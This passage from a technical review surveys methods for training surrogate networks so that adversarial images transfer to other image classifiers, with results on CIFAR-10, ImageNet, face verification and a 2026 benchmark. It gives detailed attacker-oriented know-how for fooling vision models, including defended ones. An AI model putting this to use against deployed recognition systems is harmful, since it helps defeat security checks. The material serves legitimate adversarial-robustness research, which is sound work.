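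On ImageNet, Gubri and colleagues combined a ResNet50 trained with SAM at ρ = 0.4 with eight transfer techniques and attacked ten targets with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Replacing the standard surrogate with the SAM one raised the success rate in 77 of the 80 comparisons. Against a VGG19, the success rate rose from 27.0% to 71.5% with momentum and from 45.4% to 85.3% with input diversity.

For some targets, changing the attack still helped more than changing the surrogate. A plain attack on the SAM surrogate transferred better than an input-diversity attack on the standard surrogate to four ResNet-type targets and VGG19, but worse to DenseNet201, two Inception networks and two transformers. The gains from SAM and input diversity also added up better than those from SAM and the Jacobian penalty. Against Inception-v3, the success rate was 8.0% with neither method, 20.5% with SAM alone,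 30.7% with input diversity alone and 64.2% with both. One plausible reason is that input diversity keeps the perturbation from overfitting to the surrogate, which happens even when the surrogate is well trained.

### Fine-tuning one surrogate into an ensemble

Attacking several surrogates at once usually improves transfer, but training each one from scratch takes a lot of computation. Large geometric vicinity (LGV) requires less. It continues training a finished surrogate at a high constant learning rate, saves the weights at intervals, and attacks the saved models in turn. Gubri and others introduced LGV in 2022, using ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for the extra training.

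Zhang and colleagues varied the starting surrogate and the fine-tuning method on CIFAR-10, with a learning rate of 0.05. The table gives the success of targeted attacks against DenseNet121 at 4/255.

| Starting surrogate | No fine-tuning (%) | SGD (%) | SAM (%) | SAM and Jacobian penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.4 | 53.4 | 65.7 | 68.1 |
| SAM | 55.8 | 51.3 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 64.5 | 60.2 | 67.6 | 70.0 |

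Fine-tuning with SGD improved the standard surrogate by 17 points but worsened the SAM surrogate by 4.5 points and the combined one by 4.3, even though the attacker now had many models instead of one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SGD at a high learning rate drives the weights out of the region that SAM found. The fine-tuning method mattered more than the starting point. Fine-tuning a standard surrogate with SAM gave 65.7%, slightly better than using SAM in both stages, although the difference is within the error bars.

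On ImageNet, Gubri and colleagues saw a milder version of this conflict. SGD fine-tuning improved their large-neighborhood SAM surrogate on nine of the ten targets, for example from 58.2% to 70.3% against VGG19. However, the resulting ensemble did worse on three targets, including another ResNet50 (88.7% compared with 93.3%), than an ensemble built from a standard surrogate. The two experiments differ in dataset, SAM neighborhood size and attack type, so it isn't clear why SGD fine-tuning hurt in one and mostly helped in the other. Gubri and colleagues proposed using SAM for the fine-tuning as future work, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest it would help.

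### Untested combinations

Zhang and colleagues tested nine changes to standard training: mixup, CutMix, Cutout, label smoothing, adversarial training, SAM and three gradient penalties. They trained surrogates with two of the 36 possible pairs. Gubri and colleagues left the combination of SAM and slight adversarial training to future work, although it is an obvious candidate. In their ImageNet comparison, SAM produced the better surrogate for five targets and slight adversarial training for the other five.

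The most informative untested combination is a gradient penalty with CutMix or mixup. The penalty should recover much of the lost transfer if mixing hurts mainly by making the surrogate rougher, but little of it, especially at 4/255, if the altered labels turn the surrogate's gradient away from the target's. The second outcome seems more likely, because the Jacobian penalty raised cosine similarity to a standard VGG16 by about a third, while mixup and CutMix cut it by about three quarters.

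Testing every on-off combination of the nine methods with three seeds each would take 1,536 surrogates per dataset. A smaller design with CutMix, label smoothing, the Jacobian penalty and SAM would need 48, a third of the number that Zhang and colleagues trained for their single-method experiments. It would show whether a penalty or SAM can restore transfer from a surrogate trained with the usual methods for improving accuracy, which matters to an attacker who can fine-tune a downloaded model but lacks the resources to train one from scratch.

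Zimmer and Karame used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that looks for the best trade-offs between competing goals, to tune the target's learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size together. Their goals were resistance to transfer attacks and to query-based attacks, and groups of networks trained on separate parts of the data achieved the best balance. An attacker could run the same kind of search on the surrogate, with smoothness and same-architecture similarity as the two goals, because both can be measured without access to the target.

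## Surrogates trained expressly to transfer

Most of the training methods discussed so far came from work on accuracy or robustness, and researchers only later measured their effect on transfer. A smaller group was designed expressly to improve transfer. The papers introducing these methods often report gains of 20 points or more, but they use different surrogates, targets, attacks and budgets. A February 2026 benchmark tested most of the methods under one protocol, and its results support some of the claims better than others.

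### Teacher labels on mixed images

Yang and colleagues call their surrogate a dark surrogate model (DSM), after "dark knowledge", a name for the information in the small probabilities that a classifier gives to wrong classes. The method needs a teacher, which can be any finished classifier for the same task, and a student, which becomes the surrogate. The student minimizes

−Σ tₖ·log pₖ, summed over all classes

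where tₖ and pₖ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to class k for the same CutMix image. Training repeats three steps:

1. Paste a random rectangle from another image into each training image, with the share of the area drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Run the mixed images through the teacher and keep its full output probabilities as the labels. The usual CutMix labels, which go by area, play no part.
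3. Run the same images through the student, compute the loss and update the student's weights.

The student starts from random weights, so the attacker must do one ordinary training run plus a forward pass through the teacher for every batch. Yang and colleagues consider the extra computation negligible.

The table gives untargeted success on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. In each row the teacher is the normally trained network of the surrogate's own architecture.

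| Surrogate and target | Normal training (%) | Teacher labels only (%) | Teacher labels and CutMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 to DenseNet121 | 73.0 | 74.1 | 90.7 |
| ResNet18 to MobileNetV2 | 70.0 | 68.2 | 87.8 |
| DenseNet121 to ResNet18 | 45.2 | 46.2 | 72.2 |
| MobileNetV2 to ResNet18 | 38.2 | 41.3 | 64.2 |

Teacher labels without CutMix make almost no difference, because the teacher has fitted the CIFAR-10 training images and assigns the true class a probability close to 1 on nearly all of them. Its labels are therefore almost the same as hard labels. When Yang and colleagues ran 50,000 CutMix images through a ResNet18 teacher, its predictions were clearly less confident on roughly 40% of them.

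CutMix with its usual labels makes a surrogate worse because the surrogate must learn to respond to the size of the pasted rectangle, which a network with standard training doesn't do. A student trained on a teacher's outputs instead learns to respond as a standard network would. For example, if the rectangle adds only a patch of sky to a cat picture, the teacher might output 97% cat.

The mixed images also give the student more information about the teacher. On an ordinary picture, a gap of 12 between the cat and dog scores and a gap of 20 both produce a cat probability of almost exactly 1, so the label doesn't show the size of the gap. If the teacher gives a mixed image 70% cat and 20% dog, the gap is ln 3.5, or about 1.25, and the student has to match it. Matching the teacher at many points between the classes also constrains the student's slopes, which the attack follows.

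This explains why the student transfers no worse than its teacher, but not why it transfers better. In the first row, the teacher is the normal ResNet18, which has a success rate of 73.0%. A student of the same architecture could reach the lowest possible loss by copying the teacher exactly, but it would then transfer only as well as the teacher. The 17.7-point gain must therefore come from what the student fails to copy. Perhaps a teacher's quirks are harder to learn from its outputs than the features it shares with other networks, so the student learns fewer of the quirks.

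Results with other teachers on ImageNet are compatible with that guess. Yang and colleagues used the same strong attack as in their augmentation comparison. Against Inception-v3, the success rate was 79.8% with a normal DenseNet121 surrogate, 92.6% with a DenseNet121 student of a DenseNet121 teacher, and 97.8% with a DenseNet121 student of a ResNet18 teacher. Against the defended target that was hardest to fool, the three rates were 44.1%, 63.0% and 80.9%. A teacher with a different architecture isn't always better, though. Against Inception-v3, a ResNet18 student did slightly worse with a DenseNet121 teacher (90.5%) than with a ResNet18 teacher (92.4%). Yang and colleagues leave open which teacher is best.

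Hard labels seem to reduce transfer even in small amounts. An earlier distillation method blends the teacher's probabilities with the hard label. When Yang and colleagues varied the blend for a ResNet18, transfer rose steadily with the teacher's share and was best with no hard label.

The CIFAR-10 figures come from an attack that takes a single full-size step, so the surrogate's curvature plays no role. Teacher labels on mixed images must therefore improve the direction of the gradient at the original image. They may also make the surrogate smoother, because the gain on ImageNet was larger with several steps. For a ResNet18 surrogate against Inception-v3, the gain was 9 points with a single step and 19 with a ten-step momentum attack. Yang and colleagues did not measure smoothness or gradient similarity.

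The method can build on other improvements when they are applied to the teacher. With a ResNet18 teacher adversarially trained at a budget of 0.1, targeted attacks on Inception-v3 succeeded 46.2% of the time from the teacher and 63.1% from the student. The method also works on face verification, where a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. At 8/255, impersonation attacks on the widely used ArcFace model succeeded 60.6% of the time with a normal surrogate, 69.9% with teacher labels alone and 76.8% with CutMix as well. Teacher labels alone helped here, presumably because a teacher that separates thousands of similar faces is less certain than one that separates ten kinds of object.

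### Model alignment

Model alignment, which Ma and others presented at the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2024, also trains a surrogate to match another network's predictions. According to the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the attacker fine-tunes an already trained surrogate to reduce an alignment loss, which measures how far the surrogate's predictions diverge from those of an independently trained "witness" model. Each step requires a forward pass through the witness, but an attacker who can download both networks doesn't need to train either from scratch.

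The method probably helps by increasing gradient similarity. Two independently trained networks should agree where they rely on the same image features and disagree where one relies on a quirk, so penalizing disagreement should weaken the surrogate's quirks. The danger, as with a teacher, is that a surrogate that copied its witness perfectly would only replace its own quirks with the witness's.

### Lipschitz-regularized fine-tuning

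A function's Lipschitz constant is the most that its value can change per unit of change in its input. Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *LRS*, a paper at the AAAI conference of 2024, fine-tuned a pretrained network so that its loss has a small constant near each image. They tested three training losses:

LRS-1: J(x, y) + λ₁·‖∇ₓJ‖²

LRS-2: J(x, y) + λ₂·‖∇ₓ²J‖²

LRS-F: J(x, y) plus both penalties

LRS-1 is the input-gradient penalty with the gradient's length squared, and LRS-2 penalizes curvature directly. The main novelty is a training loop that needs little computation. Each LRS-1 step works as follows.

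1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and keep its signs, d.
2. Move the image a distance h along d and compute the loss there.
3. Add λ₁·[(J(x + hd) − J(x))/h]² to the ordinary loss and update the weights.

The algorithm treats d as fixed, so LRS-1 needs no double backpropagation. LRS-2 replaces the two losses in step 3 with two gradients to estimate the curvature along d without building the Hessian. Fine-tuning lasts 10 epochs, and each training step takes a few times the usual computation.

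The published algorithm can't be exactly what Wu and colleagues ran. If d is a vector of plus and minus signs, the quotient in step 3 estimates the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries rather than the gradient's length, and on ImageNet that sum is about 300 times larger. With the reported λ₁ = 5 and h = 0.01, a rise of 0.01 in the loss would add 5 to the training objective. The step for LRS-2 is 1.5, which is larger than the pixel range. Both settings make sense if the implementation rescales d to length 1.

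The table gives average untargeted success for PGD, over five targets on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, 4/255 (%) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 (%) | ImageNet, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.8 | 64.9 | 27.7 |
| LRS-1 | 58.9 | 91.6 | 64.5 |
| LRS-2 | 64.2 | 93.7 | 67.6 |
| LRS-F | 68.9 | 95.5 | 69.9 |

The gains from the two penalties largely overlap. On ImageNet, each adds 37 to 40 points alone, and together they add 42. The gains also hold with a stronger attack. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, Admix averaged 49.4% on the original surrogate and 80.1% on the LRS-F one.

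Wu and colleagues measured the effect of fine-tuning on the surrogate by searching near each test image for the largest change in the network's output per unit of change in the image. For the ImageNet ResNet50, the average fell from 977 to 58 with LRS-1, 53 with LRS-2 and 50 with LRS-F. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, it fell from 5.5 to between 0.6 and 0.8, slightly less than the reduction "by more than an order of magnitude" that the paper claims. Fine-tuning therefore made the network's output less sensitive to small changes in the image, and didn't just make the network more confident.

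There is less evidence on other properties. A plot of one loss surface looks smoother after fine-tuning, but Wu and colleagues do not report Hessian eigenvalues or gradient similarity to the targets. They also found that fine-tuning lowered the loss PGD images caused on the surrogate and raised the loss they caused on a target, as slight adversarial training does.

### Training through the attack

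An attacker could also make transfer itself the training objective. Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack*, assume that the attacker already has one or more ordinary classifiers, called source models. Instead of attacking those directly, the attacker trains a new network, the meta-surrogate, so that images crafted on it fool the source models. With θ for the meta-surrogate's weights, training maximizes

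Σ J(Fᵢ(x_adv), y), summed over the source models Fᵢ

where x_adv is the image that an attack on the meta-surrogate produces from x. The source models stay fixed. Each training step has four parts:

1. Run several rounds of an attack on the meta-surrogate, recording every operation.
2. Feed the altered images to every source model and add up the losses.
3. Backpropagate from that sum through the source models to the altered image, and then back through every round of the attack to θ.
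4. Change θ in the direction that raises the sum.

Ordinary PGD would block step 3. It takes the sign of each gradient entry, and a tiny change in the weights almost never changes a sign, so no information flows back. During training, Qin and colleagues therefore replace the sign with

g/Σ|g| + 0.01·(2/π)·arctan(g/mean|g|) + 0.01·sign(g)

The arctan term smoothly approximates the sign function. For a gradient entry that is 0.1, 1 or 10 times the average size, (2/π)·arctan gives 0.06, 0.50 or 0.94. The last term still passes back no gradient, but it ensures that every pixel changes by a minimum amount. Removing the arctan term lowered the attack's success rate by at least 17 percentage points against each of eight CIFAR-10 targets. Once the meta-surrogate is trained, the attacker returns to standard PGD.

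The objective trains the meta-surrogate only to turn an image and a label into a gradient that points towards the source models' weaknesses, and to keep doing so over several rounds. It does not reward correct classification. The method therefore trains both alignment and the stability of the attack's path, without measuring either. Seven rounds worked best on CIFAR-10. Results got worse with more rounds, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of backpropagating through so many steps.

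This method takes the most computation of those that train one surrogate. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues used eight source models and seven rounds. By a rough count, each round takes four passes through the meta-surrogate (forward, backward, and back through both) and each source model takes two, so a training step takes 44 passes, compared with two in ordinary training. The meta-surrogate has only 13 layers, which reduces the computation, but the attacker also has to obtain the source models. Qin and colleagues don't report training times.

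On CIFAR-10 at 15/255, images from the meta-surrogate fooled a MobileNetV3 91.8% of the time, compared with 51.8% for PGD on the eight source models together and 70.2% for PGD with momentum. The closest competitor, AEG, trains a separate network to generate perturbations. It reached 90.8%, and the meta-surrogate beat it by 1 to 6 points across the eight targets. The larger improvements reported in the paper's text are relative. For example, the "54.8%" improvement over one earlier attack is a rise from 59.3% to 91.8%.

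The ImageNet results depend heavily on the source model. With Inception-v3 as the only source, the meta-surrogate fooled Inception-v4 90.9% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the best earlier attack. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the source, it fooled Inception-v3 only 44.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier attack. Qin and colleagues suspected that the small ResNet they used as the meta-surrogate was a poor match for that source, and replacing it with a simplified Inception network raised the rate to 64.3%. The meta-surrogate's architecture therefore also matters, and an attacker can't be sure which one to choose without testing on other models.

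### Matching the data distribution

Another approach ties the surrogate's gradient to the data instead of to other networks. Let p(x|y) be the probability density of images within class y, which is higher for more typical images of the class. The gradient of log p(x|y) with respect to the pixels points towards more typical images, and the opposite direction leads away from them.

*Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) argues that pushing an image out of its original distribution should make many different models fail on it, because they all learned from that distribution. For a targeted attack, the image should move into the distribution of the chosen class. *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective* (ICLR 2022) reports that some images can fool several models when a little Gaussian noise is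 added, and that adversarial examples made from these images transfer much better. Its proposed explanation is that the images lie in low-density regions, where no model is well trained.

A method called Distribution Relevant Attack (DRA) builds this idea into the surrogate. As Wang and colleagues describe it, DRA fine-tunes a network on its ordinary classification loss plus the distance between two gradients:

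J(x, y) + λ·distance( ∇ₓ log p_θ(x|y), ∇ₓ log p(x|y) )

Here p_θ is the density that the surrogate's scores imply, and p is the true density. An attack that lowers the surrogate's density for the true class should then move the image away from real pictures of that class.

The true density is unknown, but a standard technique called score matching avoids the need for it. If s is the surrogate's gradient ∇ₓ log p_θ(x|y), then half the squared distance, averaged over the data, equals

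average of [ ½‖s‖² + trace(∇ₓs) ] + a constant

The trace sums the curvature of log p_θ over all pixels, and the constant doesn't depend on the surrogate's weights. The first term penalizes a gradient with respect to the image, much like the penalties that make a surrogate smoother. The second favors a density that peaks at real images. This fine-tuning should therefore change both the size and the direction of the surrogate's gradient, so any gain in transfer could come from either. The trace requires extra backward passes, but estimating it with random vectors keeps their number small.

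The method also fits the distribution-shift hypothesis, because it holds the surrogate's gradient to the original data explicitly.

### Bayesian surrogates

Ordinary training ends with one set of weights, although many others would fit the data about as well. Bayesian methods describe the possible weights with a probability distribution called the posterior. In *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) draw several sets of weights from the posterior in every round of the attack and change the input to raise the average loss of the resulting networks.

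The simplest posterior is a Gaussian: take the trained weights ŵ and add independent random noise of standard deviation σ to each one. This needs no further training. Fine-tuning then makes the noisy networks better by minimizing the highest loss that any likely change Δw to the weights can cause:

minimize over ŵ: max over Δw of L(ŵ + Δw)

Li and colleagues approximate the loss as linear in Δw, and the worst change then lies straight along the gradient, as in SAM. With ρ for the length of that change, the training objective becomes

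L(ŵ) + ρ·‖∇L(ŵ)‖

which is a penalty on the gradient with respect to the weights. Each step computes the gradient at ŵ and again a small distance uphill, and uses the difference between the two to estimate the second-order term. If the second point were the full distance ρ away, the update would be exactly SAM's. The cost per training step is the same, about twice the usual amount. The attack also becomes more expensive, in proportion to the number of networks drawn per round.

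Finally, Li and colleagues learn the shape of the noise from the data with SWAG, an existing method that averages the weights from different points in training and records how they vary. The table shows the average success at 4/255 of adversarial examples made on a ResNet18 surrogate against six CIFAR-10 targets.

| Surrogate | One-step attack (%) | Multi-step attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.5 | 43.1 |
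| Noise on the weights, no fine-tuning | 36.2 | 57.4 |
| Noise and fine-tuning | 47.0 | 79.0 |
| Noise shaped by SWAG, with fine-tuning | 50.7 | 83.4 |

Fine-tuning contributes the most. Zhang and colleagues found that a penalty on the weight gradient gave uneven results for a single network, so combining it with sampling may explain why it is dependable here. Fine-tuning also made the sampled networks more accurate. At σ = 0.009, the accuracy of the least accurate of 100 samples rose from 90.59% to 91.91%.

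Averaging gradients over sampled networks improves the attack's direction, since it helps even when the attack takes a single step. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a perpendicular, network-specific part of length 3. The cosine between one network's gradient and the shared part is then 0.32. If the network-specific parts are unrelated, averaging nine gradients shrinks their contribution to length 1 and raises the cosine to 0.71. Networks sampled around the same ŵ have related network-specific parts, so the real gain is smaller. The multi-step gains are about twice as large as the single-step gains, which suggests that the averaged gradient also changes direction less along the attack's path.

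Gubri and others attacked a posterior in 2022, before Li and colleagues did. They used cSGLD, a training method that adds noise to the updates and repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, so that the saved weights resemble draws from the posterior. Li and colleagues approximate the posterior and sample from it differently. LGV, also by Gubri and others, saves weights during fine-tuning at a high learning rate and is a less formal version of the same idea. A follow-up to Li and colleagues' work, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023), extends their method to input augmentations, so that the attack runs over many networks and many versions of the image at once.

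Wu and colleagues report that their Lipschitz-regularized surrogates considerably outperform every state-of-the-art method in their ImageNet comparison, but that comparison leaves out LGV and the Bayesian surrogate, although the paper describes both. Their results can be compared directly with those of Li and colleagues, who used the same surrogate architecture, budget and ten targets, because the two papers list identical figures for the seven baseline attacks they share.

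| Target, ImageNet, 8/255 | LRS-F (%) | LGV (%) | Bayesian surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 97.8 |
| ResNet152 | 78.2 | 80.4 | 97.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 50.1 | 45.8 | 73.1 |
| DenseNet | 75.2 | 88.2 | 98.0 |
| MobileNet | 76.2 | 87.2 | 97.5 |

LRS-F does worse than LGV on four of these five targets and worse than the Bayesian surrogate on all five, by 17 to 23 points. But LRS-F is a single network, so each round of the attack takes less computation.

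### One protocol for most of the methods

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues attacks 1,000 images in 10 rounds with a perturbation limit of 16/255. By default, it uses momentum and a ResNet50 surrogate. The 13 targets are four convolutional networks (including that ResNet50), four vision transformers and five defenses. The benchmark measures success by the target's misclassification rate.

The benchmark's overall averages aren't quite fair to every method. They include the ResNet50, which is the surrogate itself for most methods and raises their averages with success rates of 90% to 100%. For the meta-surrogate and the dark surrogate model, Wang and colleagues used networks trained by the methods' developers, so the ResNet50 is a real transfer target. The attacks in the table with LGV and the Bayesian surrogate also use all four convolutional networks at once, according to its caption,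 though LGV's 80.6% on Inception-v3 suggests that it had no access to that network. The last two columns below, which are means of the published rates, avoid both problems because no method used a transformer or a defended model as a surrogate.

| Surrogate or attack | Published average, 13 targets (%) | Four transformers (%) | Five defenses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50, momentum | 38.3 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
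| Ordinary ResNet50, input diversity | 49.6 | 40.5 | 38.1 |
| Meta-surrogate | 47.0 | 28.9 | 37.2 |
| Dark surrogate model | 58.3 | 45.4 | 45.9 |
| LGV | 58.8 | 44.6 | 44.1 |
| Model alignment | 66.1 | 59.2 | 51.0 |
| Bayesian surrogate | 74.1 | 71.0 | 56.6 |
| Distribution matching (DRA) | 86.4 | 82.0 | 82.3 |

The meta-surrogate's benchmark results conflict most clearly with its paper's claims. Qin and colleagues report that it beats earlier attacks by large margins in almost all tests. In the benchmark, input diversity on an ordinary ResNet50 does as well, with both averaging about 45% when the ResNet50 column is excluded. The meta-surrogate is ahead by 12 to 19 points on VGG16, MobileNetV2 and Inception-v3, but 12 points behind on the transformers, which the original paper didn't test. Training against convolutional source models may have taught it weaknesses that only convolutional networks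 share.

Qin and colleagues also claimed especially large gains against adversarially trained models. In the benchmark, the adversarially trained target was fooled by 40.4% of images from the meta-surrogate and 40.6% of images from an ordinary surrogate. Even the weakest attacks reach about 40% on this target, so most of that figure is probably the target's error rate on unaltered images. The original tests used targets with a different and usually weaker form of adversarial training, which may explain the discrepancy.

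In the benchmark, as in Yang and colleagues' own experiments, the dark surrogate model gained about 20 points over momentum on an ordinary surrogate. But the benchmark compares a network that they trained with a ResNet50 that they didn't. In their experiments, momentum on a normal ResNet18 fooled Inception-v3 62.0% of the time at the same budget, compared with 37.4% for the benchmark's ResNet50. Some of the gain in the benchmark may therefore come from a weak baseline, because of either the ResNet50's architecture or its training.

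Li and colleagues claimed that their Bayesian surrogate had an advantage of roughly 19 points over the best earlier method on ImageNet. It still does well in the benchmark, where it is 15 points ahead of LGV. Wang and colleagues didn't test Lipschitz-regularized fine-tuning, so the side-by-side figures above remain the best evidence on how that method ranks.

Distribution matching (DRA) leads on every transformer and every defense, and its margin is widest on the defenses. It fooled the adversarially trained target 70.8% of the time, while no other method in the table exceeded 50%. Adversarially trained surrogates also do well against adversarially trained targets, so DRA may make the surrogate somewhat robust. Consistent with this, the attack fooled the fine-tuned surrogate itself 94.3% of the time, below the usual 99% or more. If the surrogate is more robust, DRA's lead could shrink at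 smaller budgets, where a robust surrogate is harder to fool. The benchmark includes only one budget.

The fine-tuning seems essential to DRA's success. A related method, Intrinsic Adversarial Attack, also tries to align the attack with the gradient of the data distribution, but it does so without changing the weights. It replaces the network's ReLU units with a smooth function and rescales its residual blocks. Its average was 48.1%.

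A good attack on an ordinary surrogate can still beat all of these surrogates. An attack called OPS, which averages gradients over many transformations and random perturbations, reached 91.2% from the standard ResNet50. Wang and colleagues warn against directly comparing methods of different kinds, since an attacker can combine them, but they didn't test any combinations. They recommend that papers report how much compute each method uses, but their own tables omit this. So an attacker with limited compute can't tell from the benchmark whether to use it to train the surrogate or to run an attack that needs more compute.

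Training the surrogate to transfer also helped in the benchmark's targeted tests. SASD-WS, which combines SAM with distillation from the network's own outputs, had an average success rate of 42.2%, and the Bayesian surrogate 40.5%, compared with 26.2% for an attack on an ordinary ensemble of four networks. But attacks using either of these trained surrogates succeeded less than 1% of the time against four of the five defenses.

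## Strong augmentation in publicly released models

Most purpose-built surrogates require the attacker to train or fine-tune a network. Downloading a trained one is much easier, because libraries such as torchvision and timm (PyTorch Image Models) offer hundreds of ImageNet classifiers that load with a line of code. Developers trained these classifiers for accuracy, and many recent training recipes combine several of the methods that lowered transfer in controlled experiments.

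### What a modern recipe contains

Ekin Cubuk and others introduced RandAugment as a simpler replacement for AutoAugment, which uses a long automated search to find good combinations of image operations. RandAugment chooses operations at random instead of searching for them. Applying two operations per image from its list of 14 gives 14 × 14 = 196 possible sequences, so training might rotate and then darken one copy of a cat picture, then shear and sharpen the next. AugMix, a related method, blends several altered copies of the same image and adds a loss term that encourages similar predictions for all of them.

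Training recipes usually combine strong augmentation with long training. A network trained for hundreds of epochs on unaltered images tends to overfit, and a network trained on heavily altered images needs more epochs to learn them. DeiT, a family of vision transformers that Hugo Touvron and others released in 2021, is a typical example. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and process them as a sequence instead of sliding small filters across the image. Torchvision's second set of ResNet50 weights comes from a similar recipe.

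| Component | DeiT | ResNet50, second torchvision weights | Effect on transfer in controlled experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random image operations | RandAugment | TrivialAugment (one operation per image) | Not isolated |
| Blanking out a random region | 25% of images | 10% of images | Small loss (Cutout) |
| Mixup or CutMix | Every batch | Every batch | Large loss |
| Label smoothing | 0.1 | 0.1 | Large loss |
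| Length of training | 300 epochs | 600 epochs | Loss after the best epoch of ordinary training |

Both recipes mix a larger share of the training images than the 90% in the strongest setting Zhang and colleagues tested. Both also smooth the labels by an amount that, on its own, sharply reduced transfer on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. The combined reduction may be smaller than the sum of the two, because mixup and CutMix already spread probability over more than one class, so smoothing changes the labels less.

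Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues isolated RandAugment, AutoAugment or AugMix in their surrogate experiments. The closest evidence comes from Cutout, which also changes only the pixels and did little harm to transfer. If changed labels are the main cause of poor transfer, RandAugment should be fairly harmless too, and most of the damage from a modern training recipe should come from mixing and label smoothing. AugMix might even help, since its extra loss term penalizes sensitivity to changes in the image, much as a gradient penalty does. These are guesses, and Cutout may be a poor guide to RandAugment because it leaves most pixels unchanged, while RandAugment changes colors and shapes across the whole image.

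Torchvision's two sets of ResNet50 weights suit a first test because they share an architecture. The first set was trained for 90 epochs with random crops, flips and hard labels, and reaches 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet. The second was trained for longer, with mixing and label smoothing, and reaches 80.9%. Attacking the same targets from both would measure the effect of the whole recipe on transfer, but not the contribution of each change. The second recipe also averages the weights during training, which tends to lead to flatter regions of the loss surface and might recover some of the lost transfer.

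The choice of weights can easily go unnoticed. Torchvision's older loading option returns the first set, while the "DEFAULT" option returns the second, so two papers that both use "a torchvision ResNet50" as the surrogate may be using quite different models. The difference in weights may partly explain why the ordinary ResNet50 in the February 2026 benchmark transferred so much worse than Yang and colleagues' normally trained ResNet18.

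### Two versions of one vision transformer

Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of ViT-B/16 released in timm. ViT-B/16 is a transformer that splits a 224×224 image into patches of 16×16 pixels. The first version had the usual pretraining followed by fine-tuning with mixup and RandAugment. The second was trained from scratch with SAM, an optimizer that favors flat regions of the loss. The table gives the results at a perturbation budget of 16/255 against the first target in their comparison, a ResNet-101.

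| ViT-B/16 surrogate | Accuracy (%) | Success against ResNet-101 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned with mixup and RandAugment | 84.5 | 23.8 |
| Trained from scratch with SAM | 80.2 | 48.4 |

The SAM version was 4.3 points less accurate, but its adversarial examples transferred about twice as often, so an attacker who chose the more accurate model would have had the worse surrogate.

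Zhang and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why vision transformers often make poor surrogates for attacks on other kinds of network. They suggest that the default way of training transformers may limit how well their adversarial examples transfer, whereas Muzammal Naseer and others had argued in 2022 that existing attacks were too weak to exploit transformers fully. Both explanations can be true, but the comparison shows that architecture alone doesn't determine how well a transformer's adversarial examples transfer, because the two surrogates have the same architecture.

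It can't show which part of the training matters, because pretraining, optimizer and augmentation all differ. Three yes-or-no differences give eight possible training recipes, and the comparison covers two that differ in all three. The controlled experiments on ResNets help to judge how much each could contribute:

- **Optimizer.** On ImageNette, SAM multiplied the odds of untargeted success (successes divided by failures) against VGG16 at 8/255 by 3.5.
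- **Augmentation.** The weakest mixup setting divided the odds against DenseNet121 at 16/255 by 3.8.
- **Pretraining.** Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned every ImageNette surrogate from a pretrained network, so their experiments say nothing about its effect.

The odds of success for the two transformers differ by a factor of 3.0, so either the optimizer or the augmentation could account for the whole gap. If both had the same effects on transformers as on ResNets, and those effects were independent, the factor would be about 13. Transformers may therefore respond less to these changes, or pretraining may help transfer and partly offset the harm from mixup. This is only a rough check on magnitude, because the ResNet figures come from ten-class surrogates and different targets.

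Pretraining could plausibly help or hurt transfer. Transformers are usually pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images, compared with 1.3 million in ordinary ImageNet. The distribution-shift hypothesis implies that a network pretrained on other data would align less well with a target trained only on ImageNet. But a larger and more varied dataset might teach the network the features that most networks share.

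A cleaner comparison would start from the SAM version and change one thing at a time. Xiangning Chen and others showed in 2022 that SAM adds 5.3 points to the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 trained from scratch with only simple cropping and flipping. Comparing attacks made with their two networks, with and without SAM, would isolate the effect of the optimizer, and adding mixup and RandAugment to the SAM recipe would do the same for augmentation. Until someone makes these comparisons, the result supports a practical warning about the usual weights better than any claim about augmentation in particular.

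### Released models with defenses

Attackers can also download classifiers that researchers built to resist attack. Several recent studies tested such classifiers as surrogates, and their results seem at first to disagree.

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine attacks across 181 models. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection that ranks defenses by their accuracy under AutoAttack. They used 18 models as surrogates and attacked the other 163. Using every defended model as a surrogate would have taken too much computation, so for each dataset they picked the least robust, the median and the most robust defended models.

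*Defense That Attacks* used fewer models but controlled for architecture. Its surrogates were DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny/16, each in two versions, one with standard weights from TensorFlow's library and one put through "free" adversarial training. That method repeats each batch several times and needs far less computation than ordinary adversarial training because it uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. The 16 targets were larger networks from eight architectures, again in both versions.

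The table gives the share of adversarial images that the targets misclassified. The figures for Fenaux and colleagues come from VNI-FGSM, a momentum attack that also samples gradients near the current image, and use the median defended model as the robust surrogate. The figures for *Defense That Attacks* are 100 minus the reported accuracies.

| Surrogate | Target | *Defense That Attacks*, ImageNet, 16/255 (%) | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 (%) | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 (%) |
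|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 67.1 | 58.2 | 85.6 |
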